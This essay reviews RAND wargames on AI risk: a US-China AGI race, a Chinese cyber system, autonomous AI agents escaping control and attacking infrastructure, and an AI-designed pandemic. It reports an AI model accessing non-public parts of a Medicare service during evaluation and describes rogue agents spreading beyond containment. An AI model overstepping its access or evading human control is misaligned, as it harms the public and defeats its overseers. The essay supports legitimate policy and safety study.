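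A player could believe both that AGI will give its first owner a permanent lead and that a rushed AGI could escape human control. That player has the hardest choice, because slowing down risks Chinese dominance and speeding up risks the worse outcome of losing control of AGI. A player who held neither belief would have little reason to take drastic action. RAND's published summary doesn't include the number of players who held each view.

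An entente would again be hard to verify. Each government would need some confidence that the other wasn't continuing in secret, and the crisis began when US intelligence agencies discovered a huge Chinese programme. Large data centers are hard to hide, but an inspector who finds one can't easily tell whether it is training a forbidden model or running ordinary services. The second turn might make a deal easier in one respect, because if the American company is ahead, the United States can offer restraint as a concession. In the first turn, it would mostly be asking China to abandon a programme in return for the United States forgoing a success it didn't yet have.

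Countering China can mean anything from tighter export controls to military force. According to the headline of *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026), the official wants the United States to consider striking Chinese data centers to prevent China from reaching AGI. The proposal sounds milder in the article's short description, which mentions preparing drills in response to China's AI development. A strike would require unusual confidence in the kind of forecast that divided the Two Moonshots players, because if the forecast was wrong, the United States would have attacked a nuclear power to stop something that wasn't going to happen.

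Some RAND researchers have since looked for strategies that don't require settling the dispute first. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States give priority to avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI, however its development proceeds, and keep as many long-term options open as possible, rather than try to win the race or restrict its pace. This is attractive to a committee that can't tell whether a 12-month timetable is realistic, but less satisfying for anyone convinced that the lead will be permanent, who would regard falling behind as the strategic disaster.

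Predd and Chessen, who both worked on the Two Moonshots report, also wrote *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) with three others. The paper argues that people need to be able to live alongside AI and keep meaningful control over their own affairs, and that creating those conditions requires a sufficiently stable global security system. If these goals depend on each other, a safety policy that ignored competition with China would fail, and so would a competitive policy that wrecked stability. This gives both sides in the exercise a reason to listen to each other, though the committee would still have to decide how much of a lead to give up.

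### Cyber Surprise

In Cyber Surprise, China deploys an AI system for cyber operations that outclasses American defences. According to an automated summary of RAND's March 2026 report, which covers six runs, players preferred a forceful response. They considered acquiring or disrupting the Chinese system and wanted to build an equivalent quickly. They also discussed the role of allies and whether to disclose what the government knew. Automated summaries can easily omit qualifications and minority views, so this one is a weaker source than RAND's own summary of Two Moonshots.

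Having a cyber weapon is different from using one, and the United States doesn't regard the existence of its own offensive cyber forces as an attack on anyone. If the committee treated deployment alone as grounds for retaliation, other countries could apply the same rule to American systems. The case for a forceful response is that China might use the system at any time, and doing nothing could suggest that the United States would tolerate it.

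The risks also depend on what kind of force the committee is considering. Retaliating with cyberattacks would escalate the conflict in the one area where China has just gained an advantage, and would expose American hospitals, banks and power companies to counterattack. Economic sanctions or military deployments would draw on other American strengths but could widen the crisis. The weaker the country's cyber defences are, the more careful it has to be about starting an exchange of cyberattacks, even though players might also feel the strongest need to act then.

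Acquiring the system, or detailed knowledge of it, would help the United States find and repair the weaknesses it exploits. Disrupting the system might delay the threat. These aims can conflict, because an operation that damages the system may alert China to the access that American spies were using to study it. Even a successful disruption might last only days or weeks, because China could keep copies of the software in several places and move it to other computers. Attacking the data centers themselves could do more lasting damage, but it would be an attack on Chinese territory.

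Building an equivalent offensive system might deter China, but it wouldn't by itself protect an American water company. The system would be most useful for defence if it could find flaws in American networks before China exploited them. People would still have to repair those flaws, often on old equipment that operators can't easily switch off. The government would also probably have to rely on private AI companies to build the system, which raises the same questions as Two Moonshots about money, data and what the companies should give in return.

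Gradual preparation would avoid some of this rush. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) recommends that policymakers expand the pool of government AI experts and their access, make critical infrastructure more resilient, integrate AI responsibly into cyber defences, and keep running wargames on the subject. The first three would help against an AI-enabled attack from any country. They would also give a future committee more choices, because a country that can absorb an attack has less need to prevent every one.

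Allies could contribute intelligence, technical skill and support for sanctions. Many use the same commercial software as the United States, so they would probably be vulnerable to the same system and have a strong reason to cooperate. But telling each additional government the details would increase the risk of a leak. Allies might also prefer a quieter response if they expected to suffer the first retaliation. The committee would have to decide whether to consult them before acting or inform them afterwards.

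Disclosure is difficult for a similar reason. Private companies own most of the networks that need protection, and they can't repair flaws they don't know about. A public warning would reach them quickly, but it could also frighten people and show China how much the United States had learned. The government could instead give network operators the information they need to make repairs without saying where it came from. US agencies already have a process for deciding whether to disclose each software flaw they discover. If an AI system kept finding new flaws, officials might have to make hundreds of these decisions in a few days.

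The premise that better cyber tools would give China a major strategic advantage also deserves some scepticism. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) argues that publicly known cyber operations have largely fallen short of strategic expectations because three characteristics have confined most of them to tactical uses. He thinks AI will probably change all three, though not equally. A Chinese system could therefore be much better than American defences and still not decide a conflict, if one of these characteristics continued to limit it. The committee would want to know what China could achieve with the system, which is harder to establish than whether it can breach a particular network.

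As usual in the series, nobody played China, so the players' preference for force was not tested against a Chinese response. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a July 2026 exercise in which US lawmakers faced an AI agent playing China.

### A forecast lead and an actual one

When a Chinese lead is only a forecast, as in Two Moonshots, the committee has to decide how much to spend and risk on something that may never happen, and better evidence about China's timetable might not exist anywhere. Once China has deployed a system, the committee no longer has to debate whether one is possible. It still has to find out how good the system is and what China intends to do with it, but these questions are narrower, and officials can learn something about them by examining attacks and testing their own networks.

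Sudden arrival also leaves less time to prepare. A 12-month forecast gives time to invest, negotiate and repair weak defences, although not to do everything the players wanted. In Cyber Surprise, the same repairs would have to happen while China could already exploit the weaknesses. Governments can steal or disable a system only once it exists, although they could try to sabotage the programme building it before then.

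The dispute over definitions matters much less in Cyber Surprise, because players can find a powerful cyber system alarming without deciding whether it is AGI. This may help explain why the Cyber Surprise players leaned towards force while the Two Moonshots players divided over the basic direction of policy. It could also be that Cyber Surprise described a more immediate threat, offered more forceful options, or attracted different people. RAND could test the first explanation by giving similar groups two versions of Two Moonshots, one in which China plans to reach AGI and one in which it already has.

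Outside researchers have not settled whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the race itself. The volume that RAND published with Perry World House considers this question. Two Moonshots suggests that the two are hard to separate, since uncertainty about China's progress is one reason players want to race. A year after the Perry World House volume, *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, set aside whether or when AGI will arrive and examined how it could affect US-China competition, a subject it said had received comparatively little rigorous attention.

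An agreement with China probably becomes harder to reach once one country has a real lead. While both are still trying to reach AGI, each has something to gain from mutual restraint because neither knows who would win. In Cyber Surprise, the United States would be asking China to give up an advantage it already had, and would need to offer something valuable in return or make a credible threat. Players who favoured an agreement therefore had good reason to seek one early, although they would then have had the least evidence to convince everyone else that it was necessary.

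## An attack by AI agents that no one controls

In Robot Insurgency, the committee has to respond to an attack on American soil before anyone can identify the attacker, whereas players in the two China scenarios knew which country they were worried about. The committee later learns that no government or group controls the attack. The four runs took place over two months, starting in spring 2025, and only about a third of the players were current or former officials.

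### From an unknown attacker to uncontrolled agents

The scenario opens with a cyberattack that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and a fictional intelligence assessment describes similar attacks around the world. The targets include self-driving vehicles and water systems. RAND calls these "cyber-physical systems", meaning software-controlled machines that act on the physical world. An intruder who takes over a car can kill someone directly, which is much harder to do by stealing data.

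According to Smith and colleagues' synopsis, the fictional government is considering a digital shutdown partly to contain AI agents, which are programs that can pursue a goal through many steps without a person directing each one. So players probably had some reason to suspect AI from the start, but they didn't know whether anyone was giving it orders.

A week later, investigators trace the attack to autonomous agents that are already spreading through digital systems worldwide, taking control of factories and undermining economies, militaries and society. Nobody knows the agents' motives, and they don't communicate. Smith and colleagues sometimes refer to "agents" and sometimes to a single "rogue AI agent". The difference could matter a lot in a real crisis, because one agent might not share another's weaknesses, and an agreement with one might not bind the rest.

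RAND designed the scenario to cover both large AI-enabled cyberattacks and loss of control. Smith and colleagues reason that the two are related because a rogue AGI would have to act through computer networks, at least at first.

The robots reflect other RAND research. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that a single software update could put millions of robots in the service of an AI-enabled adversary. They describe a "robotics insurgency" in which a hostile state or a misaligned AGI coordinates attacks by many machines at once. In their main example, an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach puts a million people at direct risk and disrupts a third of the country's container shipping capacity. Vermeer and Smith worked on both this paper and the exercise, so the paper helps explain the scenario's premise but isn't independent support for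 it.

### Why the response depended on the attacker

All four groups discussed who was most likely to be responsible, and their preferred response changed completely with the answer.

| Suspected attacker | Response that players favoured | What they wanted from China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and respond assertively, to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Nothing, since China would be the opponent |
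| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Participation in the coalition |
| An uncontrolled AI agent | Lock down networks to stop it from spreading | Rapid, close cooperation |

Players considered these responses mutually exclusive. The United States can't easily rush forces towards the Taiwan Strait while asking Beijing for deep cooperation on securing the world's networks, because Chinese leaders who saw the mobilisation might well decide that the request was a trick. But if the United States tried cooperation first and China was behind the attack, it would have lost days when it could have been reinforcing the region, and might have told the attacker which US networks were weakest.

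Knowing the odds doesn't solve this problem. Suppose intelligence agencies thought there was a 60 percent chance that China was responsible and a 40 percent chance that nobody was in control. Splitting the response 60/40 would make little sense, because a partial mobilisation could be large enough to end cooperation but too small to deter China. The committee would have to pick one response, or take steps that would help in either case while it waited for better evidence.

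How long the government can wait depends on what the attacker does next. Players in all four runs worried about further attacks and wanted to know how damaging they might be. They said that not knowing would make them favour more aggressive responses and preventive measures, even disruptive ones. That is understandable, but it means the less they knew about the threat, the more willing they were to take steps that would be hard to reverse if they had the wrong attacker.

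The responses may be less incompatible than players thought. The United States and the Soviet Union kept up crisis contacts during the Cold War while preparing to fight each other. A government could put its forces on alert without moving them, and tell China why. Two hours isn't much time to work out such a combination. Still, it would be far easier to ask China for help before mobilising against it than afterwards.

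The attack could also have different causes. A state might launch AI agents deliberately and then lose control of them, much as the Morris worm of 1988 and the NotPetya attack of 2017 spread further than the people behind them seem to have expected. If the agents came from a Chinese military programme, China would be to blame, but its engineers would also know the most about how to stop them, so the United States would need help from the government it wanted to punish. If the agents came from an American company, other countries might see the United States as the attacker, and the committee would have to persuade Beijing that the attack was an accident.

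Players recognised part of this problem and wanted ways to find out where the agents came from or who owned them, and separately whether the attack was accidental or intentional. An investigator could have answered these questions wrongly in at least one small real incident. OpenAI said that in June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The company reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. OpenAI could explain the intrusion because it knew the model was its own, but an official who found only the intrusion might reasonably have suspected a foreign spy.

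A state could also try to make its attack look like an accident. CSIS concluded from its Red Kraken exercise, in which an AI agent played China, that Beijing could slow an American mobilisation while keeping its role ambiguous. Blaming uncontrolled AI would be a convenient way to do this. An attack carried out mostly by AI agents could still have a human sponsor. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign, probably sponsored by the Chinese state, in which AI agents carried out an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical operations on their own.

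Players in every run suggested that the government invest in quickly analysing and attributing AI-enabled attacks. This would clearly help it choose a response, but might help less with carrying one out. By the second turn, players knew what had attacked them but still had great trouble finding a way to stop it.

### Actions worth taking whatever the cause

Since finding out who was responsible might take too long, players looked for no-regret actions, worth taking whoever it was. They wanted to strengthen the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military assets such as command and communications systems. They also wanted to isolate data centres that might be compromised, and to plan how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and self-driving vehicles.

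These actions don't depend on who the attacker is, but some could still be mistakes. A data center that might be compromised might also run hospital records or payroll systems, and isolating it could destroy evidence investigators need. The case for isolation is strongest when officials have good reason to suspect a particular site. Planning how to neutralise robots costs little, but carrying out the plan could be very expensive. Hardening has the fewest drawbacks, but it usually takes months, so it is mainly something to do before a crisis.

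Vermeer and colleagues are less optimistic about restricting robots in advance. They think there are few, if any, comprehensive no-regret restrictions, because the abilities that make a robot dangerous in the wrong hands also make it useful. A humanoid robot that can move around a house and handle objects could care for an elderly person or attack them. Their view is compatible with the players' because the players were choosing emergency measures after people had already died. A legislature deciding whether to ban a popular product years before any attack would find the economic cost much harder to accept.

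Vermeer and colleagues therefore favour limiting robots to the abilities their jobs require and banning only the riskiest combinations. They also want manufacturers to design robots for safety from the start and meet set security levels. They point out that a hacked robot vacuum cleaner can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid.

### Shutting down connected machines

Players in every run wanted to shut down machines that the attackers might have infected and to cut critical infrastructure off from further attack, though they doubted that the government could do this on a large scale. Many of the machines might be imported, so officials would need quick help from both foreign and American companies.

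This is awkward if the suspect is China. Vermeer and colleagues write that many leading makers of humanoid robots are Chinese. If American homes and businesses came to depend on their robots, a targeted shutdown could require help from Chinese companies while the committee was still deciding whether to treat China as an enemy. The committee might get that help if both governments believed the AI was out of control, but probably not if the United States had already mobilised.

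Stopping a machine isn't always safe, either. A malfunctioning ground robot can often stay where it is, but a drone has to come down somewhere. Vermeer and colleagues suggest that machines should avoid people first and critical infrastructure second, and then move to a safe place to await repair. Players wanted to know what they could disconnect in water and power systems without causing a catastrophe for the people who relied on them.

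Some players suggested building physical shutdown switches into machines, because an intruder who controlled the software might be able to block a remote command. Remote shutdown is much faster, but an attacker who gained control of it could disable ambulances and delivery trucks across the country. With physical switches, a person may have to visit each machine. A thousand technicians who each handled 100 machines a day would need ten days to reach a million machines, while the agents in the scenario spread worldwide within about a week.

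The two groups that discussed shutdown switches while considering how to prevent the crisis also raised concerns about security and civil rights. A government that can disable any connected car in an emergency could use that power against its critics. Owners would want to know who could order a shutdown, how long it could last, and whether a court could overturn it. Players didn't settle on a mechanism. The government would need to agree on one with many companies before an attack for it to be of much use.

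Switching off a robot might also leave the AI agent controlling it still running. Vermeer and colleagues note that a robot without enough onboard computing power to run a large AGI model would probably be less useful to an AGI-enabled adversary. Most cheap robots presumably lack that power, so agents would have to control them from computers elsewhere. Shutting down the robots would protect the people near them, but stopping the agents would require finding those computers. Which machines officials should deal with first therefore depends on where the agents are running, which the committee might not know.

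Players also asked what the emergency measures would do to the economy and society. They expected large side effects, but didn't know how to compare them with the harm from leaving the machines running. Some of this analysis could be done before a crisis, because it doesn't require knowing anything about the attacker. For example, economists could estimate what it would cost to ground all commercial drones for three days.

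### Understanding the agents and fighting back

To choose a response in the second turn, players had to guess what the agents were trying to do. They wanted to better understand the agents' motivations and "psychology", partly so that they could try to communicate with them. The word "psychology" can mislead if it suggests that the agents have human desires. Agents carrying out a badly written instruction might ignore every threat, while agents trying to gain computing power might change their behaviour if denied it. Players could not find out which kind they were facing.

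They therefore wanted the government to be able to capture copies of the agents and study them quickly. Many pointed out that most people with the right skills now work for private companies. Some suggested building a team inside the government, and others suggested a rapid partnership with AI companies. A partnership would probably be quicker to set up and give officials access to better expertise. But one of the companies might have built the agents, and that company would know the most about them while having the most to lose by admitting that it built them. The government would want at least enough expertise of its own to check what the companies told it.

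The government would need information as well as expertise, because it has limited ability to see what an AI agent is doing on privately owned networks. Players noted that officials would depend on the networks' owners and operators for that information. A company that feared lawsuits or a fall in its share price might delay reporting a problem. Legal duties to report, or protection for companies that report early, could help, but the government would have to put them in place beforehand.

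Players in every run wanted to counterattack, though they weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which can damage electronics over a wide area. The mildest options might achieve little if the agents had copies elsewhere, and the most severe could destroy the infrastructure players were trying to save. Many of the agents would also be on computers in other countries, where a counterattack without permission could start a second crisis.

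Players asked for rules of engagement for such threats. Rules of engagement normally define when and how military forces may use force. Rules for responding to AI agents could specify who may order an attack on a commercial data center, how much evidence that person needs, and when to consult an ally whose territory is involved. Deterrence would also need rethinking, because it works by threatening something the opponent values, and nobody knew what the agents valued.

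In every run, at least some players argued that the United States would probably need AI to defend itself against AI-enabled attacks. They wanted a playbook for continuing AI research and development during a cyberattack, so that the country could quickly build and deploy new defences. This could conflict with isolating compromised data centers, because defenders might need those same data centers. Defenders would also have to trust their own AI systems just after others had escaped human control. One option would be to reserve some secure computing facilities for defence and test the AI systems there in advance.

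### Communications, backups and the public's role

All four groups recommended responses that required large-scale coordination with companies, foreign governments and civil society. According to Smith and colleagues, players in only one run pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications. Those players wanted secure, trusted communications that would still work. Their observation may be the most important in the report, because most of the other plans fail without working communications. Its absence from the other runs is a good reason not to rank ideas by how many groups mentioned them.

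Players in every run wanted backups for critical systems, including finance, food and health care. They thought the agents might have damaged the existing systems too badly for operators to recover them easily. Backups would only help if the agents hadn't reached them too and operators didn't reconnect clean systems to infected networks. Keeping this much spare capacity would be expensive, but it would also help after an ordinary cyberattack or a natural disaster, which makes it easier to justify than something useful only against rogue AI.

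Players in two runs discussed how the public might respond. In the first turn, they mainly wanted to avoid a panic that would interfere with their preferred response. In the second turn, they considered how people might protect themselves from the AI. Some thought the threat was so large that the government might need something like civil defence, with civilians possibly destroying potentially dangerous machines. Others objected that vigilantes could wreck systems needed to end the crisis and make the damage worse. Neither run produced a consensus, but players in both agreed that the government would need effective messages whatever role it gave civilians.

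Part of this disagreement may be about who can act quickly enough. If machines have physical switches, their owners are much better placed than federal technicians to use them. Asking people to turn off their own robots is also much milder than encouraging them to smash their neighbours'. But even that request depends on people receiving the message and believing it, which would be difficult if the agents could also send convincing false instructions. Players wanted the government to track the public's mood and perception of the threat, which would help officials notice when a message had gone wrong.

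### Deterring China and asking for its help

Players were very worried that China or another state might take advantage of the United States while it was dealing with the attack. They asked for flexible deterrence options, so that the president could warn off such a state without committing the country to a war. The president would still need these options if the attacker turned out to be an AI, because China could be an innocent victim of the agents and also see an opportunity in the Taiwan Strait.

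Players in all four runs said that international cooperation, including with China, would be vital against a rogue AI agent. They wanted plans for organising it quickly, because the scenario gave them very little time to set up diplomatic contacts. They also thought a back channel to China about rogue AI would help. Officials from both countries could use it to become familiar with the problem in advance, and later to coordinate a response.

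The two governments have since started to build something similar, though the channel is official rather than private. In September 2026 the United States proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). Days later, after a summit in Washington, both sides agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The military communications could matter just as much in a crisis like Robot Insurgency, since each government might misread what the other's forces were doing.

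The channel was still in development in November. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, had given no start date or details of how the two governments would handle alerts. Five days later, EconoTimes found no public information on who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify, or what either government should do after a warning. It also cited Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared answers to some of these questions, a government could mistake a technical event for an attack.

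As Bessent describes it, each government would notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models. That would help when a company or laboratory knows it has lost control of a system. It would help less in the first turn of Robot Insurgency, when nobody knows whose agents are responsible and both governments could have nothing to report. Officials would then also need to use the channel to ask questions and compare evidence. They would have to decide how much to reveal, since details that help China find the agents could also help it find weaknesses in American networks.

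Bessent also said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If both countries keep to the agreement, it should reduce the chance that a military AI system starts a crisis on its own. It can't do much about agents that have already escaped or that came from a company or criminal group. The incident channel is closer to what the players asked for, provided it works and both sides are willing to use it when they suspect each other.

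### What the scenario leaves untested

RAND chose to emphasise loss of control, and its wider framework also includes AI acting on its own among the national security problems. Smith and colleagues say it is unclear how the danger might appear, and RAND's scenario is an extreme version.

By the second turn, the agents have spread through digital infrastructure worldwide. Many players thought the government's existing capabilities were insufficient for the cyberattack, and that if a rogue AI was behind it, an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had spread so far. That seems right, given the premise. But we can learn little from it about whether the government could handle agents that had reached only a few data centers, or that needed weeks to spread. Smaller incidents like these also seem more likely to come first, if only because agents have to reach a few systems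 before they can reach many.

The scenario also skips the week in which containment might have worked. Even if players recommended isolating suspicious data centers in the first turn, which could have slowed the agents in reality, the agents spread anyway because RAND wrote the second turn in advance. The exercise therefore can't show which early actions would have made a difference, which is probably what a government would most like to know.

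The amount of damage is another assumption, and the limits that Sulmeyer sees in past cyber operations are relevant here. Real agents would need computing power and access to many different systems, and network operators would be trying to remove them. Perhaps very capable agents could overcome all of this within a week, but the scenario is not evidence that they would, because it assumes that they can.

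Players also did not have to act on a doubtful attribution for long. They started with no clear culprit and then received confirmation that autonomous agents had carried out the attack. Before getting confirmation, a real committee might receive a report that expressed moderate confidence in one explanation and included another agency's dissent. It could also receive a correction after it had acted. Since attribution determined so much of the response, it would be useful to run the exercise with a first attribution that turns out to be wrong.

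Smith and colleagues suggest changes for later runs that include rapid attribution, draft playbooks, and a version in which the United States has already invested in protecting its infrastructure. Rapid attribution might matter less than players expected if they still couldn't stop the agents, but better-protected infrastructure might give them enough time for attribution to be useful.

Smith and colleagues give no example in which the agents have spread only a little. RAND could start an exercise with agents in three data centers, one of them abroad, and let the players' decisions affect how far the agents spread. If experienced groups still couldn't agree on who should isolate the data centers or whom to call, that would be much stronger evidence of a gap in preparation than their difficulty with agents that were already everywhere.

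## An AI-designed virus and an economic collapse

In the Viral Uplift scenario, people use an AI model to generate a new virus, which escapes by accident and causes a global pandemic. Meanwhile, several governments and other groups are racing to acquire similar weapons. The danger comes from how people use AI, whereas in Robot Insurgency it comes from AI systems acting on their own. In RAND's economic scenarios, AI does much of its damage by putting people out of work.

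Researchers use "uplift" to mean the extra ability AI gives people beyond what they could do with textbooks, search engines and their own training. The scenario assumes that uplift is large, at least for whoever made the virus.

The pandemic and the arms race also call for conflicting responses. If the US government shared its findings about the virus widely, it might help vaccine developers and speed up treatment, but it might also help others copy the virus and speed up the arms race. Keeping the findings secret would force foreign laboratories to repeat the work while people were dying.

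Shenk and colleagues report that players' recommendations depended on four issues: how much AI changes biological threats, whether to restrict AI models or target particular actors, what the thresholds for escalation and deterrence are, and how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security.

### Force multiplier or game changer

If AI is a "force multiplier", people who could already come close to making a biological weapon can use it to make one faster and more cheaply. Governments would mainly need more of the defences they already have, such as laboratory security and intelligence on known weapons programmes. If AI is a "game changer", it might let people with little training make such weapons, or let experts make viruses that existing tests and vaccines don't work against. Some current defences would then be aimed at the wrong people or the wrong diseases.

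Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese apocalyptic cult, tried to use a biological agent in Tokyo and failed because its members didn't understand the bacterium they were working with, according to RAND (2024). An AI tutor might have helped them. RAND researchers tested part of this idea by asking people to play attackers and plan a biological attack, some with the internet alone and others with a large language model as well. Experts found no statistically significant difference in viability between the two groups' plans.

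An attacker with a good plan still has to carry it out in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. This is better evidence than a comparison of written plans, because the novices had to do the work themselves and random assignment makes it unlikely that those with AI help were more or less skilled to begin with.

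The trial was too small to rule out a worrying effect, though. If 5 percent of novices would finish a hard set of tasks unaided and AI doubled this to 10 percent, two groups of about 76 people would have around four and eight finishers. Chance alone could easily produce a gap that size. The result also applies only to models from mid-2025, which were well behind the best ones by the end of 2026, and it doesn't show what a determined group could do with years of practice.

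Many safety assessments assume that novices will fail because they lack tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people usually get by working beside someone experienced. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that this barrier is weaker than it seems. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. They identify what made such projects succeed and argue that language models can put much of it into words.

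A single success shows something is possible, but not how often people who try it fail. Chemistry is also an imperfect guide to work with living things, which can behave differently from one attempt to the next. Still, the example points to a limit of the trial: testing ordinary novices measures what a typical person gains from AI, while a pandemic might require only one exceptional person. If AI let one novice in a thousand succeed, a trial with 153 people would most likely miss it.

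Better experiments will help only up to a point. In January, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported that experts saw a growing gap between what evaluators can demonstrate about AI models and what the models can do in practice. The gap is worse in biology, because data are uncertain, conditions vary from place to place, and it is hard to measure how much a result depended on tacit knowledge. By the time evaluators have recruited novices, trained them in safety and analysed the results, companies may have released several better models.

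In August 2026 another RAND report called for nine safeguards against people using AI to design and release a biological weapon. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), the report considers the risk potentially catastrophic but manageable. The report's lead author told Axios that AI had not yet crossed the most dangerous thresholds. That assessment fits the trial's result reasonably well and is compatible with Brent and McKelvey's claim that AI has already raised the risk somewhat.

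None of the experiments examines the premise of Viral Uplift very directly. They test whether AI helps people with little training, but the scenario begins with an AI-generated virus that could have come from a skilled team. AI could be a game changer for experts even if it did almost nothing for novices. Players who called it a force multiplier could therefore be right about how many people could make a weapon but wrong about how bad the worst weapon could be.

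### Restricting models or pursuing people

Restricting AI models can mean training them to refuse dangerous requests, limiting who can use the most capable ones, or keeping a company from releasing a model until it passes a test. The government doesn't need to know who the attacker is to use these restrictions. But they work badly for models that anyone can download, since users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't take the copies back. They also require most developers to cooperate, including foreign ones.

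Going after particular actors means finding and stopping the states, groups or individuals who want a weapon, which interferes less with everyone else. Intelligence agencies are used to watching a few governments and known extremist groups, but they would have much more trouble with a lone person who had never attracted attention. So a player's answer should depend partly on whether AI enables new people to pursue a weapon. Going after actors makes sense if AI mostly helps states that already have biologists and laboratories, but the government would have to rely more on restricting what people can get if AI helps thousands of unknown amateurs.

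Both approaches are less effective against an accidental release like this one. A model restriction might not stop a scientist with legitimate access, and an intelligence agency looking for malicious people might overlook a respectable laboratory with poor safety practices. Neither would replace ordinary biosafety measures such as training, inspections and a duty to report accidents.

According to an automated summary of Shenk and colleagues' report, players thought containing advanced AI capabilities was probably infeasible, and the report emphasises the need for both approaches. Combining them is sensible, but a government would still have to decide how to divide its money and attention between them. The summary also mentions challenges in governing AI, which are evident outside the exercise too. In July 2026 the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for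 Biodefense* found that no mandatory federal framework required AI developers to evaluate biological risk before releasing a model. It also found that the United States had "woefully underinvested" in the capacity to do so.

An attack can also be stopped between a model's answer and a working weapon. An attacker may need to order genetic material, for instance, and the supplier can check the order and the customer. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, points out that DNA synthesis screening requirements don't cover the whole private market, so a customer whom one supplier turns away may find another. Universal screening would stop some people whom model restrictions and intelligence agencies had missed. RAND's *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* describes a January 2026 workshop with the organisation Helena, where small teams drawn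 from 22 participants proposed measures for different stages of the process, including AI models and supply chains.

### Deterrence when the release was an accident

Players also had to consider what should justify retaliation or force. The United States could respond to an attempt to acquire an AI-enabled biological weapon, to possession of one, or only to its release. Acting early could prevent a catastrophe, but the evidence would be weakest then, because a laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, has no inspection system to check. If the government waited for a release, the evidence would be clearer, but a pandemic would already be under way.

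The possibility of accidents makes deterrence even harder. If leaders expect punishment whenever a virus escapes from one of their laboratories, they have a strong reason to hide the escape, and other countries could lose days in which they might have contained the virus. But if accidents carry no penalty, an attacker can claim that a deliberate release was an accident. Punishing concealment much more severely than the accident itself could reduce this problem, but a government would have to announce that policy before an accident happened.

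For similar reasons, the players in Robot Insurgency wanted to know whether the attack was intentional. Investigators might eventually work out where a virus came from, and the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense thinks AI could help them tell natural, accidental and intentional outbreaks apart. But a president might have to decide whether to threaten another country long before the investigators finished.

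Suspicion could also speed up the race to acquire similar weapons. A government that didn't want biological weapons might start a programme because it suspected its neighbours of doing so, and might call the work defensive. US threats would reassure that government only if they also deterred its neighbours. RAND's format has no players for those other governments, so an international exercise is a better setting for this problem. NTI, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, held one on AI and biology with the Munich Security Conference (NTI, 2025). Ernest Moniz, a former US energy secretary, and the German diplomat Wolfgang Ischinger co-chaired it.

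The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report led by Elizabeth Sherwood Randall, proposes relying less on threats and more on resilience to deter attacks. If a country can detect an outbreak early, treat people quickly and keep essential services running, an attacker has less to gain. This could deter a state even when the United States would struggle to prove who was responsible. It would be less likely to deter a cult that wanted to kill as many people as possible and had no better way to do it, but the cult's attack would still do less harm.

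Resilience is expensive, however. RAND's 2024 study cites estimates that a university laboratory could recreate one dangerous virus for as little as $100,000, while developing a complex vaccine against it could cost more than $1 billion, over 10,000 times as much. Defenders can't afford to develop a separate vaccine for every virus someone might make, so broadly useful defences, such as good masks, clean indoor air and factories that can switch quickly between vaccines, are a better investment.

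### Security against scientific and commercial progress

Restrictions on AI are harder to accept because a model that can help someone make a virus more dangerous may also help a scientist understand it or design a treatment. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense expects AI to help develop drugs, vaccines and other medical countermeasures, and to improve disease detection. The players' fictional pandemic sharpened this conflict, since the government would want to stop others from copying the virus when scientists most needed powerful tools to fight it.

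One compromise is to give approved scientists access to capabilities that the public doesn't get. This would preserve much of the benefit, but someone would have to check each applicant, and small laboratories might wait longer than large companies. Foreign scientists would be an especially hard case in a pandemic, because they might be close to a treatment but their government might be among those seeking a weapon. An approval system that took months would be too slow to help unless most of the people needed already had access.

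Companies also have commercial reasons to resist restrictions. The Belfer Center describes safeguards on the most advanced models as mostly voluntary. A company that refuses borderline biology questions may lose customers to one that answers them, even if both would prefer that everyone be careful. A rule that applied to all companies would remove this disadvantage inside the United States but not abroad, and the Belfer Center also wants the country to preserve its lead in AI and biotechnology.

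How much progress is worth giving up depends on which activities a restriction would affect. A narrow rule might inconvenience a few specialists, while a broad ban on biological questions would also affect doctors, farmers and students. Players who imagined a narrow rule could support restrictions while those who imagined a broad ban objected, even if they largely agreed on the value of security and science.

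### Early warning as the highest priority

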